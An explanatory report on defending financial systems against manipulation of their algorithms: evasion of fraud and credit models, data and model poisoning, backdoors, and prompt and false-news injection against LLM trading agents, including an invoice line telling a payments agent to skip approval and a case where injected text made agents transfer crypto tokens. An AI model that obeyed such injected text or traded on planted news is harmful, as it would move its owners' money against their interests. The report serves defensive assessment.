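# Defending financial systems against targeted manipulation of their algorithms

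## How financial algorithms are manipulated

Banks, brokers, exchanges and lending platforms use algorithms to approve payments, grant credit, set prices and trade. Targeted manipulation means deliberately shaping an algorithm's input or training data so that it produces the decision the attacker wants. An attacker can do this without breaking into any computers, because shoppers choose payment amounts, borrowers fill in loan forms and traders place orders through channels the firm provides. Any of them can choose what to submit for its effect on the algorithm. Much of what researchers know about such attacks comes from adversarial machine learning, the study of how to attack and defend machine-learning models, which developed mostly through work on image recognition. But some of the clearest financial cases involve programs that don't use machine learning.

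### What the algorithms read and decide

A fraud model scores each payment as it arrives, using the amount, time, merchant, device and the customer's past. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* that these models usually work on aggregated features, which combine many earlier transactions into a picture of how a customer normally spends. If the score exceeds a threshold, the firm blocks the payment or checks with the customer. Fraud is rare. It makes up only 0.17% of the payments in one widely used European dataset, so a model that approved every payment there would be right 99.8% of the time but catch no fraud. Even so, global card fraud losses were $33.41 billion in 2024, according to *FraudBench*, a benchmark for fraud and credit models (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026).

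A credit model uses a loan application to estimate the chance that the borrower will default, and the lender uses the estimate to decide whether to grant the loan and how to price it. The applicant supplies some of the entries, but others come from credit bureaus or the lender's own records, which the applicant cannot freely change. Many of the entries are also arithmetically related. For example, the monthly instalment follows from the amount, the interest rate and the term, and nobody can have more open accounts than accounts in total. Fraud and credit models are often gradient-boosted decision trees, which consist of many small trees of yes-or-no questions, added one at a time so that each corrects the errors of those before it.

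An automated trader reads prices, completed trades and the order book, which is the list of unfilled buy and sell orders for an asset. It then places, changes or cancels its own orders. Some of these programs forecast prices with learned models, and others follow fixed rules. A market maker, for example, offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference. Other programs scan news for keywords and trade when they find a match.

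The newest kind is the LLM agent, a large language model that can take actions such as placing orders. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes the usual design. The agent receives a snapshot of the market (prices, volume, technical indicators) and text from news, social media and company reports. It returns an instruction to buy, sell or hold, a number of shares, and the prices at which to take a profit or cut a loss. Ordinary customers can now use such agents. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) lists Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull among the firms that introduced them in 2026, all on terms that leave the risk of a bad trade with the customer. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) says Robinhood alone had reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September.

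### Evasion, poisoning and injection

Evasion means deliberately altering the inputs to a model already in use so that it gives the wrong output. For example, a thief with a stolen card can keep a purchase close to what the cardholder usually spends so that the fraud detection model classifies the payment as legitimate. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

Poisoning happens earlier, in the data or updates from which a model learns. If a corrupt employee relabels a batch of confirmed frauds as honest before the bank retrains its model, the new model will tend to let similar payments through. Poisoning is harder for outsiders. Lunghi and colleagues point out that payment companies do not put their training data online, and that even many fraudsters working together would struggle to add enough transactions to matter among the huge number processed every day. That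 argument is weaker for federated learning, in which several institutions train one model jointly by sending in updates. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, finds that the poisoning of model updates is most prevalent there.

LLM agents can be manipulated in two more ways. Prompt injection is text that tries to replace an agent's instructions, such as a line in an invoice telling a payments agent to skip its approval check. Information injection supplies false but ordinary-looking news, which the agent treats as evidence. For example, an agent might read a false report that a company has lost a contract and sell the company's shares. The agent is still following its owner's instructions, and the report contains no commands for a filter to detect. Wang and Saxena argue that no defence that looks only at content can distinguish such a report from a true one of the same form. They argue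 that the defender needs either provenance (evidence of where data came from and whether anyone changed it on the way) or information about the agent's own market state.

### What the attacker knows

Security researchers classify attackers by what they know about the target. An attacker with full knowledge, which NIST calls the white-box setting, has the model's design and training data and can calculate which changes to an input will move the score furthest. *Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of attack on a logistic regression, one of the simplest learned models, trained on real card payments from 2013. The attack reduced the share of fraud that the model caught from 92% to 56%. However, 28 of the dataset's 30 columns are anonymised blends of undisclosed variables, and the attack shifted each of them by about 2.2 units, so nobody can tell what real purchase,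 if any, would match an altered record.

Few outsiders will ever have this much information about a bank's model. Testing against an attacker who does is still useful because it shows the worst case and covers adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face.

An attacker with partial knowledge might know the type of model but not its parameters, or might have similar data and know the features, which are the quantities that the firm computes from raw records. NIST singles out knowledge of the features as important in finance. Such an attacker can build a substitute model, design an attack against it and hope that the attack also works on the firm's model. This sometimes succeeds. The records that Fok and colleagues altered to fool the logistic regression also fooled a random forest, a very different type of model that played no part in designing the attack. However,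 both models had learned from the same dataset, which makes such a result more likely. Secrecy still gives some protection while it lasts. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) reports that, in a regression problem outside finance, lacking the training data and the model's prior assumptions made little difference to mild attacks but made stronger ones much less effective.

An attacker with no knowledge of the model can still send it inputs and observe the outputs. Lunghi and colleagues describe fraudsters who hold many stolen cards and learn by trial which payments go through, accepting that the bank will block some of the cards. NIST regards such attacks as the most practical because they use only the interfaces that everybody uses. Information injection requires even less, since the attacker needs only an account to post from and does not have to see any response.

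### The Associated Press hoax

At 1:07 p.m. Eastern time on 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) news agency falsely reported explosions at the White House and an injury to the president. Almost all US markets fell within three minutes, according to Selyukh's Reuters report, *Hackers send fake market-moving AP tweet on White House explosions* (2013). The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, briefly lost $136.5 billion in value and then recovered. AP staff disclosed the breach within ten minutes, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013), and Twitter suspended the account after 15. This response was quick by human standards, but too late for any program that had sold in the first three minutes.

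The identity of those programs is less certain. Two weeks later, the Wall Street Journal report *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading* (Rogow, 2013) attributed the first wave of selling to a program that matched combinations of keywords from seemingly legitimate news sources. Regulators had not yet identified the firm or firms behind it. The Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported Syria's president and had hijacked other news organisations' accounts, claimed responsibility for the hoax. Its aim seems to have been political, so the fall in share prices may have been a side effect.

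### The Timber Hill case

In the other case, two Norwegian day traders exploited a trading program without making any false statement. Timber Hill, a brokerage specialising in automated trading, used the program to make markets in several thinly traded shares on the Oslo exchange. The traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, did not know each other, but both noticed the same flaw by watching the program's orders. After every trade, the program moved both its buying and its selling price, however few shares were involved. A few small purchases could therefore raise the price at which it would buy back a much larger holding. Between November 2007 and March 2008, Veiby made a gross gain of 243,000 kroner over 42 episodes and Larsen made 156,442 kroner over 30. This was a no-knowledge attack, because neither trader had seen the program's code.

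The exchange's surveillance system raised alarms, and prosecutors charged both men with market manipulation. Oslo's district court convicted them in October 2010 and gave them suspended sentences of 120 and 90 days. An appeal court acquitted them a year later. Norway's Supreme Court upheld the acquittals by three votes to two on 2 May 2012 (Norges Høyesterett, 2012).

The majority and minority agreed that the trades met the statute's definition of manipulation because they gave misleading signals about demand and produced an artificial price, even though the trades were real and the men sometimes lost money on them. The majority acquitted because Norwegian law also contains an unwritten exception for conduct that falls within the wording of a prohibition but that lawmakers did not mean to punish. Judge Webster, writing for the majority, conceded that the men clearly intended to move the price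 and had no worthier purpose. But she also considered expert testimony that the market generally accepted such trading, and the fact that the trades were open, small and could do only slight harm to the market as a whole. The trades had even removed an inefficiency, because Timber Hill corrected its program. She added that a firm that automates may sensibly accept some losses to people who work out its pattern as a cost of doing business, and that there are objections to using criminal law to stop other investors from adapting to that pattern. She reached her conclusion "under tvil" (with doubt).

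Judge Tønder, for the minority, answered that a human trader would soon have noticed the losses and stopped, but the program kept misquoting prices for months. He said that anyone who found the flaw should have told the regulator.

So exploiting a predictable algorithm is not always unlawful manipulation, and a firm whose program has such a flaw cannot assume that the courts will recover its losses. But the ruling is narrow. The court interpreted Norway's version of a 2003 EU directive that the EU has since replaced, and it relied on the fact that the men had given no false information. The ruling therefore offers little protection to someone who plants false news, or to a spoofer, who places orders intending to cancel them. Larsen's lawyer regretted that the court had not clarified the rules on manipulation, according to the Financial Times' *Norwegian day traders cleared of wrongdoing*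 (2012).

### Real cases and laboratory results

False news has moved prices more than once. In 2000 a fake press release cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion within 16 minutes, according to Wang and Saxena. In May 2026 an attacker used prompt injection to make the AI agents Grok and Bankrbot transfer cryptocurrency tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). The wallet's operator said that about 80% of the funds came back, as BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reported. Fraudsters also adapt to payment models, sometimes successfully, as Lunghi and colleagues note.

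The calculated attacks on fraud and credit models, by contrast, are laboratory results on public datasets. So far, LLM agents have traded on planted headlines only in experiments, and Wang and Saxena used such headlines to cause market crashes only in a simulation. The evidence on poisoning financial models is also experimental. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, acknowledges that researchers have tested many defences only on simplified benchmarks, and that secrecy around financial data makes results hard to reproduce. Few cases are public, but some attacks may have gone unreported, because a bank has little reason to announce that its model was compromised.

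### Why finance differs from image recognition

Researchers who attack image classifiers usually require that the altered picture look unchanged to a person, but that test means little for payments. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) question whether a change from $200 to $201 is imperceptible, and whether that matters when a thief would much rather take $2,000. They measure the attacker's financial gains and costs instead of visual similarity. An attack is worth making only if the gain minus the cost of altering the input is at least the profit the attacker demands. For example, if disguising a payment costs $300 in new devices and accounts, a fraudulent payment of $200 loses the attacker $100, while one of $2,000 earns $1,700. The defender therefore only has to make evasion cost more than it is worth to the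 attacker, and can plan with a low estimate of the attacker's costs. Defences also need to account for the amount at stake, because Kireev and colleagues found that those which treat every evasion as equally serious can leave a model weaker against attackers who pursue large sums.

Financial records also have to follow rules that don't apply to pixels, so tests borrowed from image recognition can make a model seem much safer than it is. In FraudBench, Zeng and colleagues attacked a small neural network trained on loan data from the platform Lending Club. When they altered records freely and then discarded the impossible ones, an average of 3.7 successful forgeries remained. When they built the loan arithmetic and the limits on what a borrower can change into the attack itself, the average was 2,832.3.

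The algorithms' inputs are also open to outsiders. Anyone with a brokerage account can add orders to the order book, and anyone with a social media account can add to the posts that a trading agent reads. The firm cannot close these channels because the algorithm is designed to use them.

Firms keep retraining their fraud models because customers' habits change, so last year's security test may have covered a model that is no longer in use. Each retraining also gives attackers another chance to poison the training data, and a slow attack can look much like a change in how people shop.

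Finally, errors can spread between trading algorithms in a way that they don't between image classifiers. Many firms react to the same signal, and each firm's selling lowers the price that the others react to. A firm can therefore lose money when other firms' agents sell in response to a false story, even if its own agent ignores it. Shared models make this worse. Wang and Saxena cite a measurement in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. In June 2026, Democrats on a US House committee sent the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, 13 questions about herding and correlated trades by AI agents.

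## Assessing a financial system's vulnerabilities

Assessors first list every decision the firm has automated and the money each one controls. They then trace each input to the people who can change it, describe who might attack and what they would gain, test the attacks, and record each finding with its evidence. The order matters because teams that start by testing tend to test whatever they already know how to attack. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) compares AI red teams, which attack an AI system on its owner's behalf, with conventional cybersecurity red teams. It finds that AI red teams often attack only the model, overlook easier routes to the same result, and imagine attackers without checking what real ones do.

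### Decisions and the money they control

The list of what to assess should include programs that don't use machine learning, such as Timber Hill's market-making program, which would not have appeared on a list of AI models. It should also include settings and routine jobs. Anyone who can change the score above which a bank blocks a payment, or the data used to retrain the model that scores payments, influences the bank's decision on every later payment.

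For each decision, assessors need to know how much money it could commit before a person noticed and stepped in. If a model can approve 1,000 payments an hour of up to $500 each, it can release $500,000 in that time without any single payment looking alarming. Small losses also add up if nobody stops them, as Timber Hill's did for months. For a trading agent, the amount at risk should include whatever the agent can borrow.

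### Tracing each input to the people who can change it

A model's inputs are often several steps removed from the underlying records, so assessors have to trace each input back to a person who can influence it. In a loan application, for example, the borrower directly controls the stated income. The borrower can also change the number of open accounts that a credit bureau reports, but only slowly, by opening or closing accounts.

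*Threat analysis of a reinforcement learning trading algorithm* (Patel, 2021) describes an early example of this tracing. The security company F-Secure examined a prototype energy market in which bots, trained by trial and reward, would trade promises to use more or less electricity at a given time. Each bot read data from the marketplace and from a control module at its owner's premises. An attacker who wanted to stop one household's bot from selling energy and then demand a ransom could tamper with that household's module. Overloading a regional grid would require deceiving many bots at once, so the shared marketplace data was a better target for that attack. The bots' training also had weak points, including public software libraries and the simulated market where they practised. Patel therefore recommended securing whatever most of the bots shared.

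That analysis covers attackers who tamper with the marketplace or with data on its way to a bot. On an exchange, traders' orders are themselves the market data, so an assessor tracing that data should list everyone who can trade as someone who can change it.

### Describing the attacker

A description of the attacker should state their goal, access, budget and gain precisely enough for a tester to know which attacks are allowed. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena assume an attacker who can only post text on a public channel. This attacker doesn't know which model the agent uses, can't take over a news agency and has no money to trade with. A stronger attacker could do at least as much damage as this one.

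An attacker with only a social media account could make a trading agent place a trade, which is enough for sabotage. To profit from that trade, the attacker would also need capital and a brokerage account, and would have to place trades that might expose them. A firm can't know what to watch for unless the assessment specifies whether the attacker's goal is sabotage or profit.

Cost is harder to estimate. Kireev and colleagues compare the attacker's gain with the cost of altering an input, which requires a realistic figure for that cost, but researchers usually just count queries, the inputs an attacker submits to the model. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) shows why this can mislead. It examines a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords, past a detector they could not inspect.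 The winning team used the fewest queries, 320, but was the last to submit its solution. The third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. An attacker short of time might prefer the third-placed team's approach. The paper also reviews 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

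### What real attackers do

Apruzzese and colleagues investigated whether criminals use the calculated attacks that full knowledge of a model makes possible. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no case that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a cybersecurity company's working phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, which human experts needed to check. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the others, the researchers found evasion tricks known for decades.

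This evidence has gaps. The 9,000 pages were ones the detector could not classify confidently, so they would not include a page that had fooled it completely. Victims may also fail to notice a calculated attack. Apruzzese and colleagues say that they cannot yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the same group for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of such attacks on systems that detect network intrusions, but adds no new evidence.

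NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), gives more cause for concern. In it, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues write that researchers and others have demonstrated attacks on machine learning under real-world conditions, and that the attacks' sophistication and impact have been increasing steadily. But a demonstration against a working product doesn't show that criminals use the method. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, most of them from a list kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Academics with no malicious purpose carried out some of the attacks. In other cases, the attack would not have achieved what a realistic attacker wanted, or ordinary measures outside machine learning would have largely prevented it.

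The methods used in the known financial cases were also simple. The Associated Press hoax, the false Emulex press release and the Timber Hill trades required no knowledge of any model's internals. Simple attacks also worked in Wang and Saxena's laboratory tests, where two of their false news items changed the decisions of an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on all 15 stocks they tried. Each of the two items was about 30 words long and written without any feedback from the agent.

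Assessors should first test attacks that use trial and error, false documents or false news. They should still test calculated attacks where the possible loss is large. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, but their evidence, from 2022, predates AI agents that can write much of an attacker's code. If such agents have made calculated attacks cheaper, that evidence may understate how often criminals will use those attacks.

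### A checklist of attacks

In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, Zeng and colleagues sort attacks on financial AI into three stages of a system's life and seventeen subtypes. The table lists the subtypes in plain words, with a question an assessor could ask about each group.

| Stage | Kind of attack | Subtypes | Question for the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and updating | Data poisoning | Changed labels; changed features; added records | Who can edit or add records before the next retraining? |
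| Training and updating | Model poisoning | Shifting the whole update; shifting a few parameters; planting a backdoor | Does anyone outside the firm contribute to the model? |
| Deployment and inference | Evasion | Altering selected inputs; one-step calculation; repeated calculation; transfer from a substitute model | Which inputs can a customer or trader change, and how far? |
| Operation, monitoring and feedback | Prompt injection | Altered characters; altered words or phrases; whole instructions; instructions in outside documents or tool results | What outside text reaches an LLM agent, and what can the agent do next? |
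| Operation, monitoring and feedback | Deepfakes | Invented faces; swapped faces; fakes designed to defeat detectors | Can a face or voice alone open or recover an account? |

A backdoor is a hidden rule that a poisoned model follows only when its input contains a particular trigger. A deepfake is a synthetic or altered image, video or voice, which a fraudster might use to pass an identity check.

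The subtypes don't all need separate tests. One exercise can cover several of the four kinds of evasion, because they differ mainly in how the attacker finds the right alteration. The survey's risk ratings also need to be read with care. Zeng and colleagues give backdoors the highest rating, but only one of the three backdoor attacks they cite was tested on loan data, where it succeeded more than 90% of the time. The other two were tested only on ordinary image collections.

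Several dangers are missing from the checklist. Zeng and colleagues exclude conventional cybersecurity and any study without a learning component, so neither a stolen administrator's password nor Timber Hill's pricing rule would appear. They have no subtype for manipulating a reference price, which other contracts or programs use for settlement or lending. They also have none for spoofing, although they cite an experiment with added orders under repeated calculation. Information injection has no category of its own, and they discuss altered financial news under prompt injection. A firm that took this label literally might rely on filtering out hidden instructions, which would not stop false news. Wang and Saxena add in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* that the survey does not examine how systems behave under market stress.

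The NIST taxonomy fills some of these gaps. Vassilev and colleagues include model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by studying its answers. A thief with a copy of a fraud model could practise evading it in private. They also include attacks through the software supply chain and attacks that waste a model's time or energy, which could matter to a bank that has to approve a payment while the customer waits. They classify attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These categories are useful for describing an attacker, but they are not specific to finance, so an assessor would not learn from them that a loan's instalment must match its interest rate.

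MITRE's catalogue, ATLAS, is organised by the attacker's steps, from gathering information and gaining access to causing harm. The arrangement comes from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer networks, and it helps assessors find routes to a model through the systems around it. ATLAS also includes case studies, but assessors should check whether each one describes a crime or a researcher's demonstration. A sensible approach is to use the survey to check coverage, NIST's terms to define the attacker and ATLAS to plan the attacker's route.

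### Threat-led penetration testing

Large financial firms already have to undergo realistic attacks on their computer systems. In a penetration test, authorised testers try to break in. In a threat-led test, they imitate particular groups that intelligence suggests might target the firm, and they attack live systems without warning most of the staff. The Bank of England introduced such a scheme, CBEST, in 2014, and the European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks followed with TIBER-EU in 2018. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required firms that the authorities select to undergo threat-led tests, normally at least once every three years. The European Central Bank revised TIBER-EU in 2025 so that firms could use it to meet this requirement.

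A small control team inside the firm manages the test and keeps it secret from the firm's defenders. Outside specialists study likely attackers and write the scenarios, and a red team carries them out. Under DORA, the EU's rules, this attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks. The authority only supervises. The largest banks must hire outside testers every time, while other firms may use their own staff for two tests out of three. Afterwards the attackers and defenders review the attack together, and the firm must plan how to fix the weaknesses they found. CBEST works in much the same way, and the firm hires accredited suppliers under the regulators' oversight.

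DORA requires a test to cover several or all of a firm's critical or important functions, on the live systems that support them. Approving payments could be one of these functions, so the fraud model behind it can fall within the test. But none of the three schemes specifically requires testers to attack a model through its ordinary inputs. A red team could satisfy the rules by stealing an employee's password and reaching the payment system, without submitting a disguised payment. Whether a test covers the models as well as the network therefore depends on its scenarios.

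A firm can ask for a test scenario that targets its algorithms, and *From Firewalls to Frontiers* recommends building AI tests on the threat modelling that network testers already use. Trading models are harder to test because placing deceptive orders on a live exchange could move real prices and might itself be market manipulation. Testers would therefore need a copy of the model and recorded or simulated market data.

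### Measuring the results

An attack succeeds if it changes the decision the system would otherwise have made. Testers therefore need a baseline from the same system, not a similar one, run on the same data without the attack. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena tested a group of LLM agents that debated each trade. The attack success rate was 74.5% when they compared the group's decisions with those of a single agent that wasn't under attack, but 83.5% when they compared them with the group's own decisions without the attack.

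An attack success rate of zero may mean only that the attack had nothing to change. When the GPT-4o-mini agent already owned a stock, none of eight attacks altered its decision. Wang and Saxena don't count this as robustness, because the agent was going to sell anyway.

LLMs can give different answers to the same input, so some decisions might change even when nobody attacks the system. A null control measures how often this happens by repeating the run without an attack. Wang and Saxena did this ten times for each of 15 stocks and saw no changes in the 150 runs, which puts the average rate of such changes for those stocks below about 2%. Chance therefore explains very little of the 62% average success rate they found for false information.

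The rate ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon, so an attacker who can choose the stock and the story will do better than the 62% average. Testers should therefore report the worst case, but it can be uninformative by itself. Wang and Saxena tried 22 kinds of faked event, and every kind had a worst case of 100% because it succeeded each time on at least one stock, even though the average success rates ranged from 22% to 87%.

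An assessor should also measure results in money, because a manipulated decision may cost nothing or a great deal. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of real prices for six stocks, giving the agent $10,000 of its own and $10,000 borrowed. A single false item changed the final result by only $30 to $125 on average. Repeated false good news left the agent $1,309 better off on average than without the attack, mostly because one stock happened to rise. The attack was not harmless, though, because each false item made the agent place about $16,000 where the attacker wanted it, and the account's largest fall from its peak grew by 7.9 percentage points. An assessor should therefore report how much money an attacker can direct and how much could be lost in a bad market, as well as the loss in the period tested.

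### How many trials are enough

A system can still be at substantial risk even if every attack in a test fails. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 50 attacks and a true rate of 5.8%, this chance is 0.942⁵⁰, or about 5%. So if all 50 attacks fail, a tester using the usual 95% confidence level can rule out only success rates above about 6%. Dividing three by the number of attacks gives a quick approximation of this limit.

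A true success rate of 5.8% is high if attackers can keep trying, because someone who made 20 independent attempts would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, testers would need 299 trials without a success. To show that it is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000.

The trials also have to be independent. Wang and Saxena's two strongest items each succeeded in all 150 runs, but those were ten runs on each of 15 stocks, and repeated runs on one stock tend to give the same answer. They therefore counted 15 results and reported a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 100%. Counting all 150 would have raised the lower limit to about 98%, greatly overstating the certainty of the result. Similarly, testing a fraud model on fifty versions of the same disguised payment would tell the tester much less than testing it on disguised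 payments from fifty different customers' accounts.

### How assessments mislead

Even a large and careful test can give the wrong answer if the simulated attacker is unrealistic. Fok and colleagues made their attacker too powerful by letting it alter anonymised columns directly. The opposite error is to test with clumsy attacks, such as the FraudBench forgeries that ignored the loan arithmetic.

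Labeling false news in a test can also make a system look safer than it is. In most of their tests, Wang and Saxena put the false news in a separate block marked as adversarial. They then gave four models the same 12 items as ordinary headlines. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced, never changed its decision when the items were marked, but did so in 46% of trials when they weren't. The rate rose from 34% to 60% for GPT-4o-mini and only from 67% to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and it stayed at 70% for GPT-4.1-mini. The unmarked items also came first in the feed instead of last, so the label may not explain the whole difference. Still, a deployer needs the unmarked figures, because real attackers don't label their posts.

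Testing a model without the system around it can overstate or understate the system's vulnerability. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection system, in which the first layers block attacks that involve many attempts and only a few events reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. The system also delays its response, which makes it harder for attackers to learn from the results. Testing only the bottom model would therefore exaggerate the danger. The software around an LLM agent, however, may add to the danger, for example by running code that the model wrote after reading a false headline.

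Assessing a financial system's vulnerabilities requires examining its software as well as its design documents. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena rated seven published trading agents twice, once from the agents' papers and once from their released code. The two ratings agreed in only 39 of 63 cases. The code often scored better, partly because most of these research releases could not place orders. But QuantAgent's code lacked both the risk-monitoring agent and the stop-loss (an automatic sale after a set fall in price) that its paper described.

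### Recording the findings

Wang and Saxena tied each judgement about the code to a file and line in a fixed version of the software, and a firm can record its own findings the same way. Each finding should name the decision, the input, the assumed attacker, and the versions of the model and its settings. It should also give the undisturbed decisions, the null control, the number of independent trials, the average and worst results, and the money at risk. NIST's identifiers, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion, help teams use the same name for an attack. The record still has to state the attacker's aim, because NIST uses one identifier for indirect prompt injection whether the attacker wants to stop an agent from working, change its decisions or steal its data.

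The firm should keep the test inputs and the system's responses so another team can repeat the attack after a repair. If the assessors have seen a control only in a document, they should record it as unverified until someone has found it in the running system and tried to bypass it.

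## Defending fraud, credit and identity-check models

Before hardening a model against altered inputs, a defender has to decide how far an attacker could alter them. Image researchers usually limit how much each pixel's value can change, so that the alteration is too small to see. That kind of limit doesn't suit a payment record, whose columns measure different things. A standard distance counts switching from an Android phone to an iPhone the same as switching to another type of payment card, because each changes one category. Kireev and colleagues price the first switch at 10 cents and the second at about $20, roughly what a stolen card cost on US darknet markets when they wrote. A standard distance also counts overstating and understating income by the same amount as equal changes, although a borrower gains only by overstating it.

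### Budgets in place of distances

In place of a distance, Kireev and colleagues use their comparison of the attacker's gains and costs. They write the condition for a worthwhile attack as

g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

where x is the original record, x′ the altered one, g the gain, c the cost of the alterations and τ the smallest profit the attacker will accept. If altering the record doesn't change the gain, the most an attacker would spend on it is g − τ.

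If the disguise costs $300, an attacker willing to break even (τ = 0) would attempt a $2,000 transfer but not a $200 one. An attacker who wanted a profit of at least $500 would attempt the $2,000 transfer as long as the disguise cost no more than $1,500.

Assuming the same attacker budget for every payment therefore suits neither the $200 transfer nor the $2,000 one. A model that can withstand $300 of disguise on every payment gives up accuracy on $200 transfers to stop attacks that would lose money, but someone willing to spend $400 may still get the $2,000 transfer through. The defender can also allow for attacks that fail after the attacker has paid for them. If a $300 disguise gives the attacker a 50% chance of getting $2,000, the expected profit is $700 ($1,000 minus $300).

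### Adversarial training with a budget

Adversarial training prepares the model for attackers with these budgets. The defender first estimates what every possible change to each feature would cost an attacker, erring low. During training, an attack algorithm searches for the change to a record that most increases the model's error while staying within the budget. The model then learns from the altered record with its correct label. The algorithm has to repeat the search throughout training because each update to the model changes which alterations work.

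For a cost-bounded attacker, the search considers alterations that cost at most ε, the same limit for every record. For a gain-seeking attacker, the limit for each record is g − τ, or zero if that is negative. Training is otherwise the same, but the gain-based limit concentrates protection on the records worth most to the attacker.

Finding a realistic alteration can take thousands of calls to the model, which is too slow to do for every training record. Kireev and colleagues therefore let the training attack use impossible blends, such as a device that is 60% Android and 40% iPhone. With blends, the algorithm can follow the gradient, the direction in which the model's error rises fastest, and then adjust the result to fit the budget. They price the blends so that the attack can still reach every real alteration within the budget. This method works for neural networks but not for decision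 trees, which have no gradient.

Researchers compared adversarially trained models with a much simpler defence, which blanks out every feature an attacker can change. On 3,400 Twitter accounts, where the task was to spot bots, blanking reduced accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so adversarial training had almost no room to improve on it. Blanking reduced accuracy more on about 600,000 online payments (75.5% to 68.5%) and on 300,000 home-loan applications (68.0% to 55.6%, where guessing scores 50%). Any bank can run this comparison, and adversarial training is worth using only if it keeps more accuracy than blanking does.

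The payment experiments used TabNet, a neural network designed for tables. Without a defence, an attacker could disguise nearly every payment record in the test, at an average profit of $125. After cost-bounded training, attackers had to spend more than the assumed budget to succeed. But training against a $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that blanking became the better choice. The attacker could change only the device, email domain and card type, and all three changes together cost $20.30, so a model trained to withstand a $30 attack can't make much use of those features.

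The loan results favoured the gain-based version. Cost-bounded training did little against gain-seeking applicants, and at one budget it increased their profit. Training against attackers who wanted at least $1 million reduced the attack success rate by 40% without affecting accuracy. Gain-based training also helped against cost-bounded attackers, so Kireev and colleagues recommend it when the defender doesn't know which kind to expect. The weak point is the price list, because its dollar figures are rough estimates from 2023 or earlier, and a defender who badly underestimates an attacker's budget may get little protection. When attackers could change the payment amount itself, training still helped, but stricter training no longer reliably gave more protection.

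### Newer results, and a warning sign

Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, attacked three models of Lending Club loans by altering features that applicants can change. DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that flips a decision, did the most damage to one of the models, a transformer adapted to tables. It cut the share of defaulters that the transformer caught from 75.9% to 50.5%. Training the transformer on a mixture of attacks raised the share caught under attack to 75.6%, and lowered the share caught on unaltered records by less than one percentage point, to 75.0%.

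The defence barely changed the error rate for borrowers who repaid, which was already high. The transformer wrongly classed about 16% of them as likely defaulters with or without the defence.

A high detection rate under attack can be misleading. After training on an attack that shifts features by a fixed amount, the transformer caught 94.4% of defaulters when their records were altered that way but only 68.4% when they were unaltered. Altering records should not make defaulters easier to catch. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the model had learned to recognise the shift itself. Real applicants have no reason to alter their records by exactly that amount, and under a different attack, DeepFool, the same model caught only 64.6%. Anyone who sees a model catch more defaulters under attack should retest it with alterations of different sizes.

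Training on calculated attacks also didn't help against random changes that pushed values to their highest or lowest levels. Honest mistakes on a form can look more like these random changes than like an attack, so a lender still needs to check for mistakes separately.

In FraudBench, Zeng and colleagues measured defences with PR-AUC, which summarises how well a model ranks frauds above honest records. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of fraud in the data. On Lending Club, where 20% of loans default, an attack that kept the loan arithmetic consistent reduced an undefended neural network to 0.105, worse than random. Adversarial training raised this to 0.316. It gave smaller gains on two payment datasets and none on the European card data, where results varied widely between runs. An attacker imitating a normal customer has little need for extreme values,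 and clipping them before they reached the model did not help on Lending Club and made the model weaker on the other three datasets.

### Adversarial training for tree ensembles

Neither of these studies applied adversarial training to decision trees, the usual choice for fraud and credit. A defender can still train trees this way by finding attacks through trial and error. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest test to a bank's own system. It trained LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees, on real online card payments from a payment network, drawn from a set of 34 million, 1.2% of them fraudulent.

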